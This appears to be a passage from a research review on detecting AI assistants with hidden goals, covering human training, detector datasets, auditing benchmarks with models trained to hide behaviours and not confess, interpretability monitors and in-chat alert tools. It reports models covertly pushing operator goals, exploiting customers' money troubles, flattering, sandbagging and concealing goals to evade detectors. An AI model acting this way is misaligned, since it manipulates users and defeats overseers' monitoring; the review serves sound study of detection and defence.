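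A lesson can also teach people to recognise a technique without improving their judgement of the message. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five studies in which 7,286 people learned about emotional manipulation and then judged headlines. They got better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true headlines from false ones, because headlines can be manipulative or calm whether or not they are true. They got better at judging truth only when the researchers also drew their attention to accuracy.

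Knowing the techniques may help even less with chatbots, which can persuade people while seldom using a recognisable one, as Akbulut and colleagues found.

### Using the skill unprompted, and keeping it

Most tests of inoculation ask people directly whether a message is manipulative. Nobody asks this during ordinary use, so people have to remember the lesson by themselves. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated social media feed and watched a video of about 90 seconds partway through. Some watched a video explaining emotional manipulation. It came from *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, where it had helped people recognise manipulative posts when researchers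 asked them to.

The video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts in the feed in only one of the four experiments, by 0.16 standard deviations. That feed consisted entirely of invented posts written to test for emotional manipulation. The effect disappeared when the researchers added invented posts that used other kinds of manipulation, and it did not appear in the two experiments with real tweets. The real tweets are a less decisive test because emotional tweets aren't necessarily manipulative, and people may have had good reasons to share them.

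McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got a better result with another simulated feed. They tested 2,430 people in Britain with real misinformation posts and found that inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than labelling them as false did. People can therefore apply such lessons without being asked, but not reliably. Applying them in a conversation with a chatbot may be harder still, because the user is busy with a task and the chatbot can respond to any doubts.

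Little of this research measures how long the skill lasts. Of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 tested people immediately after the lesson. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, that followed people for about a month. The table shows how much trained people differed from untrained people in two of these experiments, in standard deviations.

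| Lesson | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |

The effects of a short video could also last for a month. The text's test was easier than the game's, because it used the same claim the text had prepared people for. The game's results come only from ratings of misleading posts, so they do not show whether people remained better at telling misleading posts from others.

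People who reread the text after about eight days were still 0.48 standard deviations ahead of untrained people after 29 days, but this was not reliably better than reading it once. Rereading improved people's memory of the lesson but not their motivation to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, memory predicted how long the effects lasted better than motivation did.

### Training people to catch human deceivers

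Psychologists have also tried for decades to teach people to detect lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), a meta-analysis by Valerie Hauch and colleagues, combined 30 studies comparing trained with untrained judges. Training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations overall. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, it improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and had almost no effect on the recognition of truths (0.06). Training therefore did more than make the judges suspicious, which would have led them to accuse more honest people.

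Judges improved most when they learned to assess what people said, for example how detailed an account was. Training on body language or tone of voice, and feedback on whether a judgement was right, had only small effects.

Lessons about content may not transfer to chatbots. People often include fewer details when they invent a story than when they remember a real event, but a language model can add any amount of detail to an event that never happened. The weak effect of feedback is also discouraging for games like *RogueAI*. Feedback might work better in that game, though, because its lying chatbot gave several reliable signs, while human liars give few.

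Phishing training shows how well people apply a trained skill during ordinary work. It teaches them to recognise fraudulent emails that try to get them to click a harmful link or reveal a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who fell for an email could receive training on the spot. On average, the trained groups fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group.

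Most employees spent very little time on the training page. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but people who finish such lessons may already be more careful. A second large trial in 2025, by Andrew Rozema and James Davis, covered 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company and found no significant effect of training on clicking or reporting.

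A training programme at a German public administration was more successful. Benjamin Reinheimer and colleagues reported in 2020 that employees were better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones immediately after the training and four months later, but not after six months. Videos and interactive examples were the most effective reminders, and their benefit lasted at least another six months. However, the employees knew they were judging emails, whereas the two American trials measured whether people fell for a phishing email while doing their jobs.

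### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need agents with and without hidden goals, built from the same model, with replies matched for tone and length. Participants would chat with each agent about an ordinary task, rate from 1 to 6 how likely it was to have a hidden goal, and name the goal if they suspected one. They would then see the agent's system prompt. If an agent was sycophantic because of its training, the prompt wouldn't reveal this, but the researchers could show how the same model answered when someone described the same situation from the other side.

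The experiment would randomly assign people to practise with this feedback, to practise without it, to read a lesson of similar length, or to do an unrelated task. Comparing the first two groups would show whether feedback helps more than practice alone. Komissarov also calls for a randomised trial comparing practice with instruction, including a delayed test of how people actually use AI.

The test would use new models and new kinds of goal. People who had practised with shopping assistants might meet an assistant that collects personal information or argues for a policy. They would take the test immediately after training and again at least a month later. The delayed test should begin as an ordinary task with an open question about the assistant, since a direct question about hidden goals would remind people of their training. Researchers should not rely on participants' own sense of progress.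 In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' ratings of their knowledge and attitudes about AI did not correlate with their scores on the science problems.

The main outcome would be d′ on the unfamiliar agents, with the criterion reported beside it:

| Result | What people learned |
|---|---|
| d′ rises and remains higher after a month | A skill that transfers and lasts |
| d′ rises but returns to its old level within a month | A skill that needs refreshing |
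| d′ rises only for agents like those in practice | The habits of particular agents |
| Hits and false alarms both rise, but d′ does not | Suspicion |

If half of the practice agents have hidden goals, people may come to expect hidden goals in half of all conversations, so part of the test should use mostly honest agents. The researchers should also record what people choose or believe after each conversation, because people who get better at telling which agents have hidden goals might not become any harder to steer.

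The experiment would have to be much larger than the studies of AI lessons so far. The workshop in the French school improved d′ by 0.27 standard deviations, if the gain was real. An experiment would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Even if training clearly improved how well people detect hidden goals, it might be of little use where such goals are rare, because most of the agents people flagged would still have none unless training also made false alarms much rarer.

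## How much of a goal can be read from the text alone

Training can help people infer an agent's goal only if the conversation contains evidence of it. If honest assistants and assistants with a hidden goal wrote the same replies equally often, no training would let a reader tell them apart. If an automatic detector can separate the two kinds of assistant by their replies, the replies must differ in some way, even if people overlook it. A detector's failure is weaker evidence that the replies don't differ, because a better detector might succeed.

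### A dataset with known goals

Jiang and colleagues, who devised the airline customer with the voucher, built a dataset for such tests. Their method compares what a model recommends by itself with what it recommends once an operator has given it a goal:

1. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in 12 areas such as health, housing and travel.
2. They asked each model about each decision 20 times without a goal. They kept the decision for that model only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of those agreed.
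3. They made the other option, which the model had not recommended, the operator's goal.
4. They wrote messages in which the customer mentions distress, money trouble, ignorance of the subject or having nobody to ask, and matching messages in which the customer says the opposite.
5. They collected replies without a goal and under four instructions. The basic instruction only states the goal. The others also tell the model to conceal it, call it company policy, or promise 100 points for success.

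Fifteen models each wrote two replies to every combination, 619,600 replies in all. Two AI judges then labelled whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed. When two human annotators agreed on a reply's label, the judges' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time.

A push alone is weak evidence of an operator's goal. The nine open-source models pushed the goal option in 13.9% of replies when no operator had asked them to, 54.1% under the basic instruction, and 26.2% under the concealing one. A reader who starts at even odds and sees a push should put the chance of a goal at about 80% if an operator with a goal would have used the basic instruction, but only about 65% if the operator would have used the concealing one. The reader would also have to know which option the model normally prefers, which customers don't know.

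Concealment removed about half of the pushes, which is a drawback for the operator. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever pushed the goal under any instruction, so a detector had almost nothing to find in its replies.

### Exploitation leaves clearer traces than its source

Jiang and colleagues gave the detectors three tasks. The scores are for small language models that they fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. These models read both the customer's message and the reply.

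| Task | Example from the airline case | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Find exploitative pushes among all replies | Pick out "take the voucher, since money is tight" | 94–97% |
| Separate exploitative pushes from other pushes | Tell that sentence from "take the voucher, it's easy to use" | 88–92% |
| Attribute a push to an operator's goal | Tell a voucher-seller from a model that likes vouchers | 86–90% |

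On the second task, the best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, where guessing would score 50%. General-purpose AI models given the question without examples averaged at most 62%. The gap may be partly because these models had to assess a whole reply at once, while the AI judges that produced the labels had scored the replies sentence by sentence. The two best general-purpose models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, are also not their makers' strongest.

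The customer's message matters because exploitation depends on how the assistant uses what the customer disclosed. To show this, Jiang and colleagues kept each reply but swapped the customer's disclosure for its opposite, and had the judges label the new pair. Where the label changed, a detector given only the reply did no better than guessing, while one given both texts was right 96% of the time. Many of the swapped pairs read unnaturally, but accuracy was still 94% on those the judges found natural. Customers have this information too, and they know what they have told the assistant better than any detector does.

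The detectors were weakest for the customers who most need them. When customers said that money was tight, the best detector missed 29% of the open-source models' exploitative pushes, compared with 10% when customers said that money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies to vulnerable people use much the same words. "I understand that money is tight" can introduce either honest advice or a sales pitch. The detectors also did worse on a kind of vulnerability that was absent from their training data, with an AUROC of 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering all four kinds.

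How well detectors could tell whether an operator was behind a reply depended heavily on the wording of the operator's instruction. Detectors trained only on replies to the basic instruction scored between 93% and 98% when the operator did not ask for concealment. When the operator told closed-source models to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the score fell to 53%, barely above guessing. The same detectors still detected exploitation about as well when the goal was concealed as when it was not. An outsider could therefore often tell that a reply exploited a customer's poverty, but not whether an operator was responsible.

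*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that evidence of a change in a system's behaviour does not identify the mechanism behind it. An operator's prompt, a developer's training or a component that makes sponsored words more likely could all produce the same biased answer.

The text nevertheless contained the evidence for attribution. When Jiang and colleagues trained the detectors on a mixture of all four instructions, without using more examples, the score on concealed pushes from closed-source models rose from 53% to 84%. The mixture helped because it included concealed pushes; without them, the score on the open-source models stayed at about 60%. But examples of other kinds of concealment were a good substitute. Detectors trained on examples of models writing like a caring friend, or giving only plain facts, scored 82% on the neutral-adviser style, which was not in their training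 data.

It is less clear what these detectors learned. The concealed pushes came from models told to hide something and adopt a certain tone, while the pushes without a goal came from models given no such instructions. A detector trained only on the neutral-adviser style scored above 90% on the other two styles of concealment but only 58% on pushes that followed the basic instruction, so it seems to have learned signs of concealment more than signs of a goal. It might therefore flag an honest assistant told to sound neutral, but the dataset contains no such assistant.

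### How two people did on the same task

Jiang and colleagues also asked their two annotators to attribute pushes, so this is one of the most direct tests of whether people can infer a hidden goal from dialogue. They judged 50 pushes involving the basic instruction and 50 involving the concealing one. The table compares the annotators' accuracy with that of detectors trained on the basic instruction.

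| Reader | Basic instruction | Concealing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 64% | 56% |
| Annotator B | 80% | 66% |
| Detector, reply only | 88% | 58% |
| Detector, message and reply | 92% | 56% |

If half the pushes in each set had a goal, as in the detectors' test sets, guessing would score 50%. Annotator A's 56% could then easily be luck, and annotator B's 66% is only just distinguishable from luck. For readers with no bias toward either answer, the two scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 and 0.8. People trying to detect other people's lies average about 0.2.

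Two annotators cannot represent people in general, and the difference between them shows how much individuals may vary. They had advantages over a customer, because they knew that some of the assistants had goals and they were not trying to buy anything. But they were also at a disadvantage, because they judged a single reply and could not ask the assistant anything.

The annotators were about as accurate on concealed pushes as the detectors that had never seen one. Those detectors improved greatly with suitable examples, which gives some reason to hope that people could too. The detectors learned from about 19,000 labelled replies, though people usually need far fewer examples than a small language model does. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether practice would help their annotators.

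Intuition about what looks suspicious may even mislead. Without examples, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 44% and 47% on concealed pushes, which is worse than guessing. They tended to find pushes from models without a goal more suspicious than those from models hiding one. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples of a concealed push, a customer who is short of money asks about a $3,000 laser treatment package. The model promises "an honest breakdown", compares the costs evenly, and only at the end mentions financing that would let the customer "lock in the lower package rate today".

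### Looking for an unknown kind of manipulation

Jiang and colleagues' detectors had a known target, but a user or auditor may not know what to look for. Srivastav and colleagues examined how much this matters with ten kinds of hidden intention: deliberate vagueness, false authority, refusal of harmless questions, invented consensus, unsafe code, covert selling, political slant, reinforcement of the user's existing beliefs, emotional pressure and disinformation.

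Researchers made small models show each hidden intention on one topic and behave normally otherwise. One version promoted Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars. To give detectors the best chance of spotting the intention, they kept the manipulation obvious and confined it to single replies. Half of the replies contained a hidden intention.

AI judges then looked for the intentions, given either a description of the one in question, descriptions of all ten, or only a general request to look for manipulation. The table shows their average hit and false-alarm rates and the d′ calculated from those averages.

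| Judge | Description given | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The right one | 88% | 10% | 2.46 |
| | All ten | 91% | 29% | 1.89 |
| | None | 80% | 19% | 1.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | The right one | 82% | 11% | 2.14 |
| | All ten | 82% | 21% | 1.72 |
| | None | 73% | 10% | 1.89 |
| o3 | The right one | 78% | 10% | 2.05 |
| | All ten | 67% | 13% | 1.57 |
| | None | 48% | 3% | 1.83 |

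Every judge did best when told exactly what to look for. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that a list of all ten intentions was the next best help, because it improved a score that combines hits with the share of alarms that are right. But for GPT-5.4 and o3, the list raised both hits and false alarms and left d′ slightly lower than with no description at all. This suggests that the list mostly made them more likely to raise an alarm, as a poor lesson might do to a person.

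Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the hidden intentions, while Claude Opus 4 caught 98% of them but also flagged 66% of the innocent replies. Srivastav and colleagues describe these as opposite weaknesses. The same calculation shows that the two models were about equally good at telling the replies apart (Claude Opus 4's d′ was 1.64) but used very different criteria for flagging them.

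Neither criterion works well when hidden intentions are rare. If 1% of replies contained one, about 14% of o3's alarms and fewer than 2% of Claude Opus 4's would be correct. Most of these judges date from 2025. Without a description, the newer GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher d′ than GPT-4.1, but the improvement was far too small to solve this problem.

Simpler detectors, which learned from labelled examples, often failed when the topic changed. One learned to recognise a model that refused harmless questions about pizza, and was then tested on the same behaviour with questions about plants. For several of the ten intentions, such detectors found almost nothing on the new topic because they had learned the subject of the conversation instead of the manipulation.

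People could recognise these intentions when they knew which one to look for. Three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read 40 replies of each kind with the definition in front of them. Their majority verdict matched the true label for 87.5% to 100% of replies, depending on the intention. They agreed least about unsafe code and vagueness. They scored far higher than Jiang and colleagues' annotators, but their task was easier because the manipulation was obvious and they had a description of it. Nobody asked them to find an intention they had not been told about.

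A smaller study, *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025), tested whether language models could detect covert sales talk. It used 630 conversations written by a language model, in which a chatbot recommended a product because the user asked for one, brought up a product unprompted, or recommended nothing. GPT-4 sorted 65.4% of the conversations into the correct type without examples, compared with 33% expected from guessing. With one example of each type, it sorted 86.4% correctly. A model of about 400 megabytes, small enough to run on a user's own device, reached 78.6% after training.

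These detectors only detect unrequested recommendations, which are one possible clue to a sales goal. The airline's customer asked whether to take the voucher or the refund, so the assistant's answer would count as solicited under Deol and colleagues' labels, whatever the operator had told it to say. A language model also wrote both sides of each conversation from a prompt that specified the type, and real sales conversations may fit these types less neatly.

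### What questioning the agent can reveal

A reader of a finished transcript has only the text, whereas an investigator can ask the model more questions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much an investigator can learn this way. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering users, trying to make them emotionally attached, and favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

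The investigator was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model at length and write the model's system prompt, which an airline's customer cannot do. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right. Using chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark tests how well an investigator identifies a goal, but not how often it would report a hidden one where none exists.

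Success depended on whether the behaviour appeared in ordinary conversation. By chatting with the models, the investigator reliably identified flattery, attempts at emotional bonding and self-promotion. It identified models that gave in to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 attempts, but this rose to 41 of 64 when it was given summaries of longer conversations that another program had staged with the same models. Although both are forms of sycophancy, flattery seems easier to recognise than unwarranted agreement, which appears only if the user makes a mistake and defends it.

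Some behaviours never appear in most people's conversations, so those people cannot find them by reading their own chats. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company, and treated everybody else normally. The investigator seldom discovered this by chatting with the model. It succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model kept writing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

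*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence on what a model reveals. An AI auditor had 15 turns to identify biases that researchers had planted in a set of models. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the auditor succeeded through conversation alone (rank correlation 0.79).

### What access to the model's internals adds

A developer can also inspect a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it writes, which may contain information that never appears in the reply. Customers and most outside auditors can't read these activations because they can't run the model on their own computers.

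People have used this kind of access to find hidden goals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score models, and to hide this. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with a range of auditing tools. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could use only a model's inputs and outputs could not identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

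AuditBench gives less clear evidence than these exercises that internal access matters. Its most successful tools used only text. The best of them gave the model many unfinished documents to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the investigator's success from 35.5% to 58.0%. Five tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

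Part of the problem was that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that grew more cheerful as a conversation went on. The summaries of staged conversations described this directly, but the investigator read them as evidence of sycophancy. People could easily make the same mistake of noticing a real pattern but naming the wrong behaviour. A tool that made models more honest also misled the investigator, because the models then confessed to faults they did not have.

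Newer methods may make activations easier to use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. The description must carry information for the reconstruction to succeed, but the training doesn't directly reward it for being true. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI auditors with this tool were also better than other AI auditors at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

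Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that even single neurons, the basic units of a model, can help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Part of their method compares a fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning, and an outsider may not have that earlier version.

Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that reading a model's replies and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because more capable models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. But many monitoring techniques are new, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

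If an operator wrote a goal into the system prompt, anyone with access to the prompt can read it there, which is simpler than inferring it from the dialogue or the activations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor who finds a model pushing users in a suspicious way could check whether the operator had asked for it. Like an intent disclosure, a register would depend on honest operators and miss goals that a model acquired in training. To find those, auditors would still need to examine the model's behaviour, its training data or its internals.

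## Tools that warn users during the conversation

An automatic detector can also monitor a conversation and alert the user to a suspicious reply before they act on it. In two experiments from 2026, a manipulative assistant had less influence on people who received such alerts. In the larger experiment, though, the researchers gave the tool the assistant's hidden goal, so the tool didn't have to infer it.

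### Alerts from an animated watchdog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, which shows an animated dog next to the chat. After each exchange, a language model checks the assistant's reply for five kinds of manipulation: flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, topics slipped in that the user never raised, and harmful advice. If it finds one, the dog barks and the user sees a message with the suspected kind of manipulation and a request to reconsider the exchange.

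The researchers had 150 Americans use GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then research a presentation about social media. The researchers scripted 10 of its 28 replies to be manipulative, two for each of five kinds of manipulation, and each led to a choice. In one, the assistant praised a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than a nearby alternative, and the participant picked one of the two. Participants could also flag any message they considered manipulative.

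One group had no tool. Two groups read a briefing about the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and two received live alerts instead. One of the briefed groups also had to write a manipulative message, and one of the alerted groups had to type a response to every alert before continuing.

| Group (30 people each) | Flagged the manipulative replies | Followed the assistant's push |
|---|---|---|
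| No tool | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and drafting exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live alerts | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live alerts with a required response | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies. The groups also gave similar answers when asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been. Yet live alerts that required no response cut compliance by 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points. Half of the people without the tool chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received these alerts.

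This was the only group that differed significantly from the one without a tool. But chance could explain the six-point difference between live alerts and a briefing, so the experiment does not show that live alerts work better. It also does not show that requiring a response makes alerts less effective. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected this requirement to make alerts more effective. They suggest that writing a response may use up attention people need for judging the message, though they did not measure attention.

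The low flagging rate among people with alerts is partly unsurprising, since someone who has just been alerted to a message has little reason to flag it. Their answers afterwards are more puzzling, because they had received about 13 alerts each but reported no more manipulation than people who had received none. Perhaps they treated an alert as a reason to reconsider their choice rather than as evidence about the assistant.

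Participants flagged only 4.0% of the flattering replies and accepted 77.0% of the accompanying suggestions, the highest acceptance rate for any kind of manipulation. They flagged claims to human experience most often (14.0%), but still accepted 73.3% of those suggestions. These figures do not measure how strongly flattery steers people, because nobody received the same suggestions without the compliments, and participants may have accepted them anyway.

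The tasks also included choices after ordinary replies. Comparing those choices would show whether alerts made people reject good suggestions too, but the paper reports compliance only for the manipulative replies.

### The same replies with nothing else to do

The paper's two lead authors also read a random sample of 150 replies to check that GPT-4o had followed the script. They saw only each reply and the user message before it, and did not know which replies were scripted to be manipulative. Using written definitions, each of them found manipulation in 45 of the 51 manipulative replies and in 2 of the 99 neutral ones, which is a high d′ of about 3.2. Participants flagged only about 6% of the manipulative replies.

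The coders' definitions explain little of this gap, since the briefed participants had also read definitions and flagged only about 10%. A bigger difference may be that the coders had to judge every reply and had no other task, whereas participants were planning a trip and had to remember to look for manipulation. Campbell and Kirmani found a similar contrast between busy shoppers and idle observers. The result suggests that people miss obvious manipulation more because they aren't paying attention to it than because they can't recognize it.

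The comparison is not a fair test, though. The coders knew the design of the experiment, including what the researchers had told GPT-4o to write. One instruction was to call the favoured option "a boutique gem" and give the alternative exactly one plain sentence, which is easy to spot for anyone who knows about it. Participants may also have noticed manipulation without clicking the flag, and those without a briefing may not have known what counted as manipulation. A fairer test would give outsiders the definitions and have them judge every reply, with half reading finished transcripts and half doing the task themselves.

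Attention probably helps less when the steering is subtle. The two annotators in Jiang and colleagues' study also had no other task, but they did little better than chance at detecting sales pushes that a model had been told to conceal.

### Labels that name the hidden goal

The second tool, DISARM, gives users much more information. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, 488 Americans chose a topic they were unsure about and sent seven to ten messages to an adviser running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The adviser had a harmful hidden goal. For example, when people asked about managing their money, it nudged them towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used one with DISARM.

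After the chatbot adviser's third reply, DISARM interrupted the chat to warn users that the adviser could be manipulative. From then on, a tag beneath each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Users who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary styled like a nutrition label showed a running count of the tactics and incentives.

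People without the tool moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's goal on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). The unadjusted difference was half a standard deviation. That is about twice the effect Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they showed people an intent disclosure before a political chat, although the two experiments used different agents and topics.

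The tool lowered people's opinion of the adviser more than their intention to act on its advice. On seven-point scales, users rated the adviser's ethics 1.8 points lower and its intentions 1.5 points lower, but their own intention to act was only 1.0 point lower.

The researchers had the adviser choose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice instead of inferring the hidden goal from the conversation. They had first tried to identify tactics and incentives from the text. When two of them labelled 100 replies, their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so the researchers abandoned the attempt.

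Agreement between coders was much higher in the AI Watchdog study than in DISARM, at 0.78 on whether a reply was manipulative. DISARM's adviser was probably harder to read, because the researchers had made it subtler after people in a trial run saw through it without help.

The 78% reduction therefore shows what a tool might achieve with access to the agent's plan. AI Watchdog is closer to what a user could install, since its detector had only the text. But it identifies a type of manipulation, and the user still has to work out what the assistant is steering towards.

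The experiment also had no honest adviser, so it cannot show whether people would reject a mistaken tag or let it make them distrust good advice. In the trial run, none of the 12 participants rejected a tag. They may have accepted the tags because the tags were right, or because people accept whatever such a tool displays.

There is some evidence that the distrust spread to other assistants. Agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7 among people who had used DISARM, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 among the others. Both groups had learned about the hidden goal by the second rating, so learning about it does not by itself explain the difference.

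### How DISARM's users answered the adviser

The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages from DISARM's users into 16 types of response, which they grouped into five categories. A message could belong to more than one.

| Category | Types of response | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | Continued normally; gave a short yes or no | 40.5% |
| Disputed the content | Questioned the reasoning; said the advice did not fit their situation or values; gave a counter-example; asked for sources | 28.4% |
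| Redirected the adviser | Asked for specifics; refused a suggestion; asked for the other side; told it to drop a style of argument | 24.0% |
| Expressed a feeling | Disbelief; discomfort; hostility | 7.0% |
| Confronted the motive | Pointed out a pattern of steering; asked if it was manipulating them; told it to stop manipulating | 4.6% |

Users disputed the adviser's statements roughly six times as often as they challenged its motive, even though the tool displayed that motive. One user who challenged the motive asked, "are you trying to manipulate me". Others made practical demands, such as telling the adviser to stop pushing paid apps.

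The count of messages without resistance seems to include those that people sent before the first notice, which makes their share less surprising. Participants wrote about eight messages each, so the first three would make up more than a third of the total. The researchers also did not code the messages of people without DISARM, so it is unclear how much the tool increased resistance.

People who resisted less tended to move further towards the adviser's goal (a correlation of 0.28). Whether they confronted the adviser about its motive was not reliably related to the direction in which their beliefs moved. Neither result shows which response protects people, because those who are already hard to persuade may argue more.

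### Wrong alerts and too many alerts

In the group that saw live alerts but didn't have to respond to them, AI Watchdog's detector missed an average of 1.3 of the ten replies scripted to be manipulative and falsely flagged about four of the other 18. About 68% of its alerts were therefore correct. If only one reply in 20 were manipulative, about 17% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates. Some of the false alerts may have caught unscripted manipulation, although the coders found little of it.

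People may follow a tool even when it is wrong. In *Feeling the Facts*, Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people a smartwatch that vibrated to flag false claims in videos. The watch only simulated a fact-checker, so the researchers could control its errors. It helped people judge what was true, but they relied on it too much when it missed false claims or flagged true ones. When a tool misses a problem in a reply, a user who expects alerts may take the silence as a sign that the reply is safe.

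The DISARM paper raises a related concern, that a tool which helps people cope with a manipulative agent may reassure them that it is safe to continue the conversation. The paper suggests that future tools should sometimes help users leave.

Warnings can be very frequent outside the laboratory. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension with 45 regular users of ChatGPT and Claude. The extension looked for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. It recorded problems silently in the first week and displayed them in the second, when it flagged 43.9% of replies, mostly for minor concerns. Even with repeated warnings about the same concern counted once, there were about 31 warnings for every 100 replies.

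It is hard to say how many of these flags were justified, because people disagree about what counts as a problem. In a test on 100 conversations, the extension agreed with the researchers 75% of the time on whether a conversation contained any problem, and an independent person agreed with them 71% of the time.

Frequent alerts may lose their effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that people can come to ignore repeated AI disclaimers, or even read them as a sign that the system is honest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that, in computer security research, people also get used to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this down.

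The experiments with AI Watchdog and DISARM each lasted a single session, too short to measure whether people keep reading warnings over time. Elangovan and colleagues displayed alerts for a week, but paid participants up to $40 extra for rating them, which gave people a reason to keep reading.

Nearly all of those participants said the extension had made them more aware of potential harms from AI, but their behaviour showed no clear change. AI Watchdog's live alerts changed participants' choices but not their reported awareness. These results do not directly conflict, because the studies measured different behaviour and the browser extension study had no control group. Together they are a reason not to judge an alert tool by whether its users feel better informed.

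### Who runs the tool, and for what purpose

A tool that checks a conversation has to read it, which creates a privacy risk. By default, Elangovan and colleagues' extension had a Claude model check ChatGPT conversations and an OpenAI model check Claude conversations. This made the check more independent, but it also sent the text to a second AI company, which participants had agreed to.

AI Watchdog's detector is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In the experiment it ran on the researchers' computers, but a smaller model could eventually run on the user's own device. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider running it on the user's device essential, partly because a company that monitored many conversations could learn which users are easiest to steer. In their study, people who trusted AI more went along with more of the assistant's attempts to steer them (a correlation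 of 0.22) and reported less manipulation (−0.33).

A tool that promises protection can also serve a hidden purpose. In December 2025, Koi, a company that sells security checks for browser extensions, examined the code of Urban VPN Proxy, which had more than six million users on Chrome. The extension advertised "AI protection" that warned people before they shared personal data with a chatbot. Koi reported that the extension also copied their entire conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants to the publisher's servers. The publisher, which is affiliated with a data broker, says in its privacy policy that it discloses AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes".

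Switching off the warnings did not stop the collection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* reported that the publisher had added the collection code in a July 2025 update, and that many users were unaware of the change because extensions usually update automatically. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the publisher, bringing the total to more than eight million users. Most of these extensions carried a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft.

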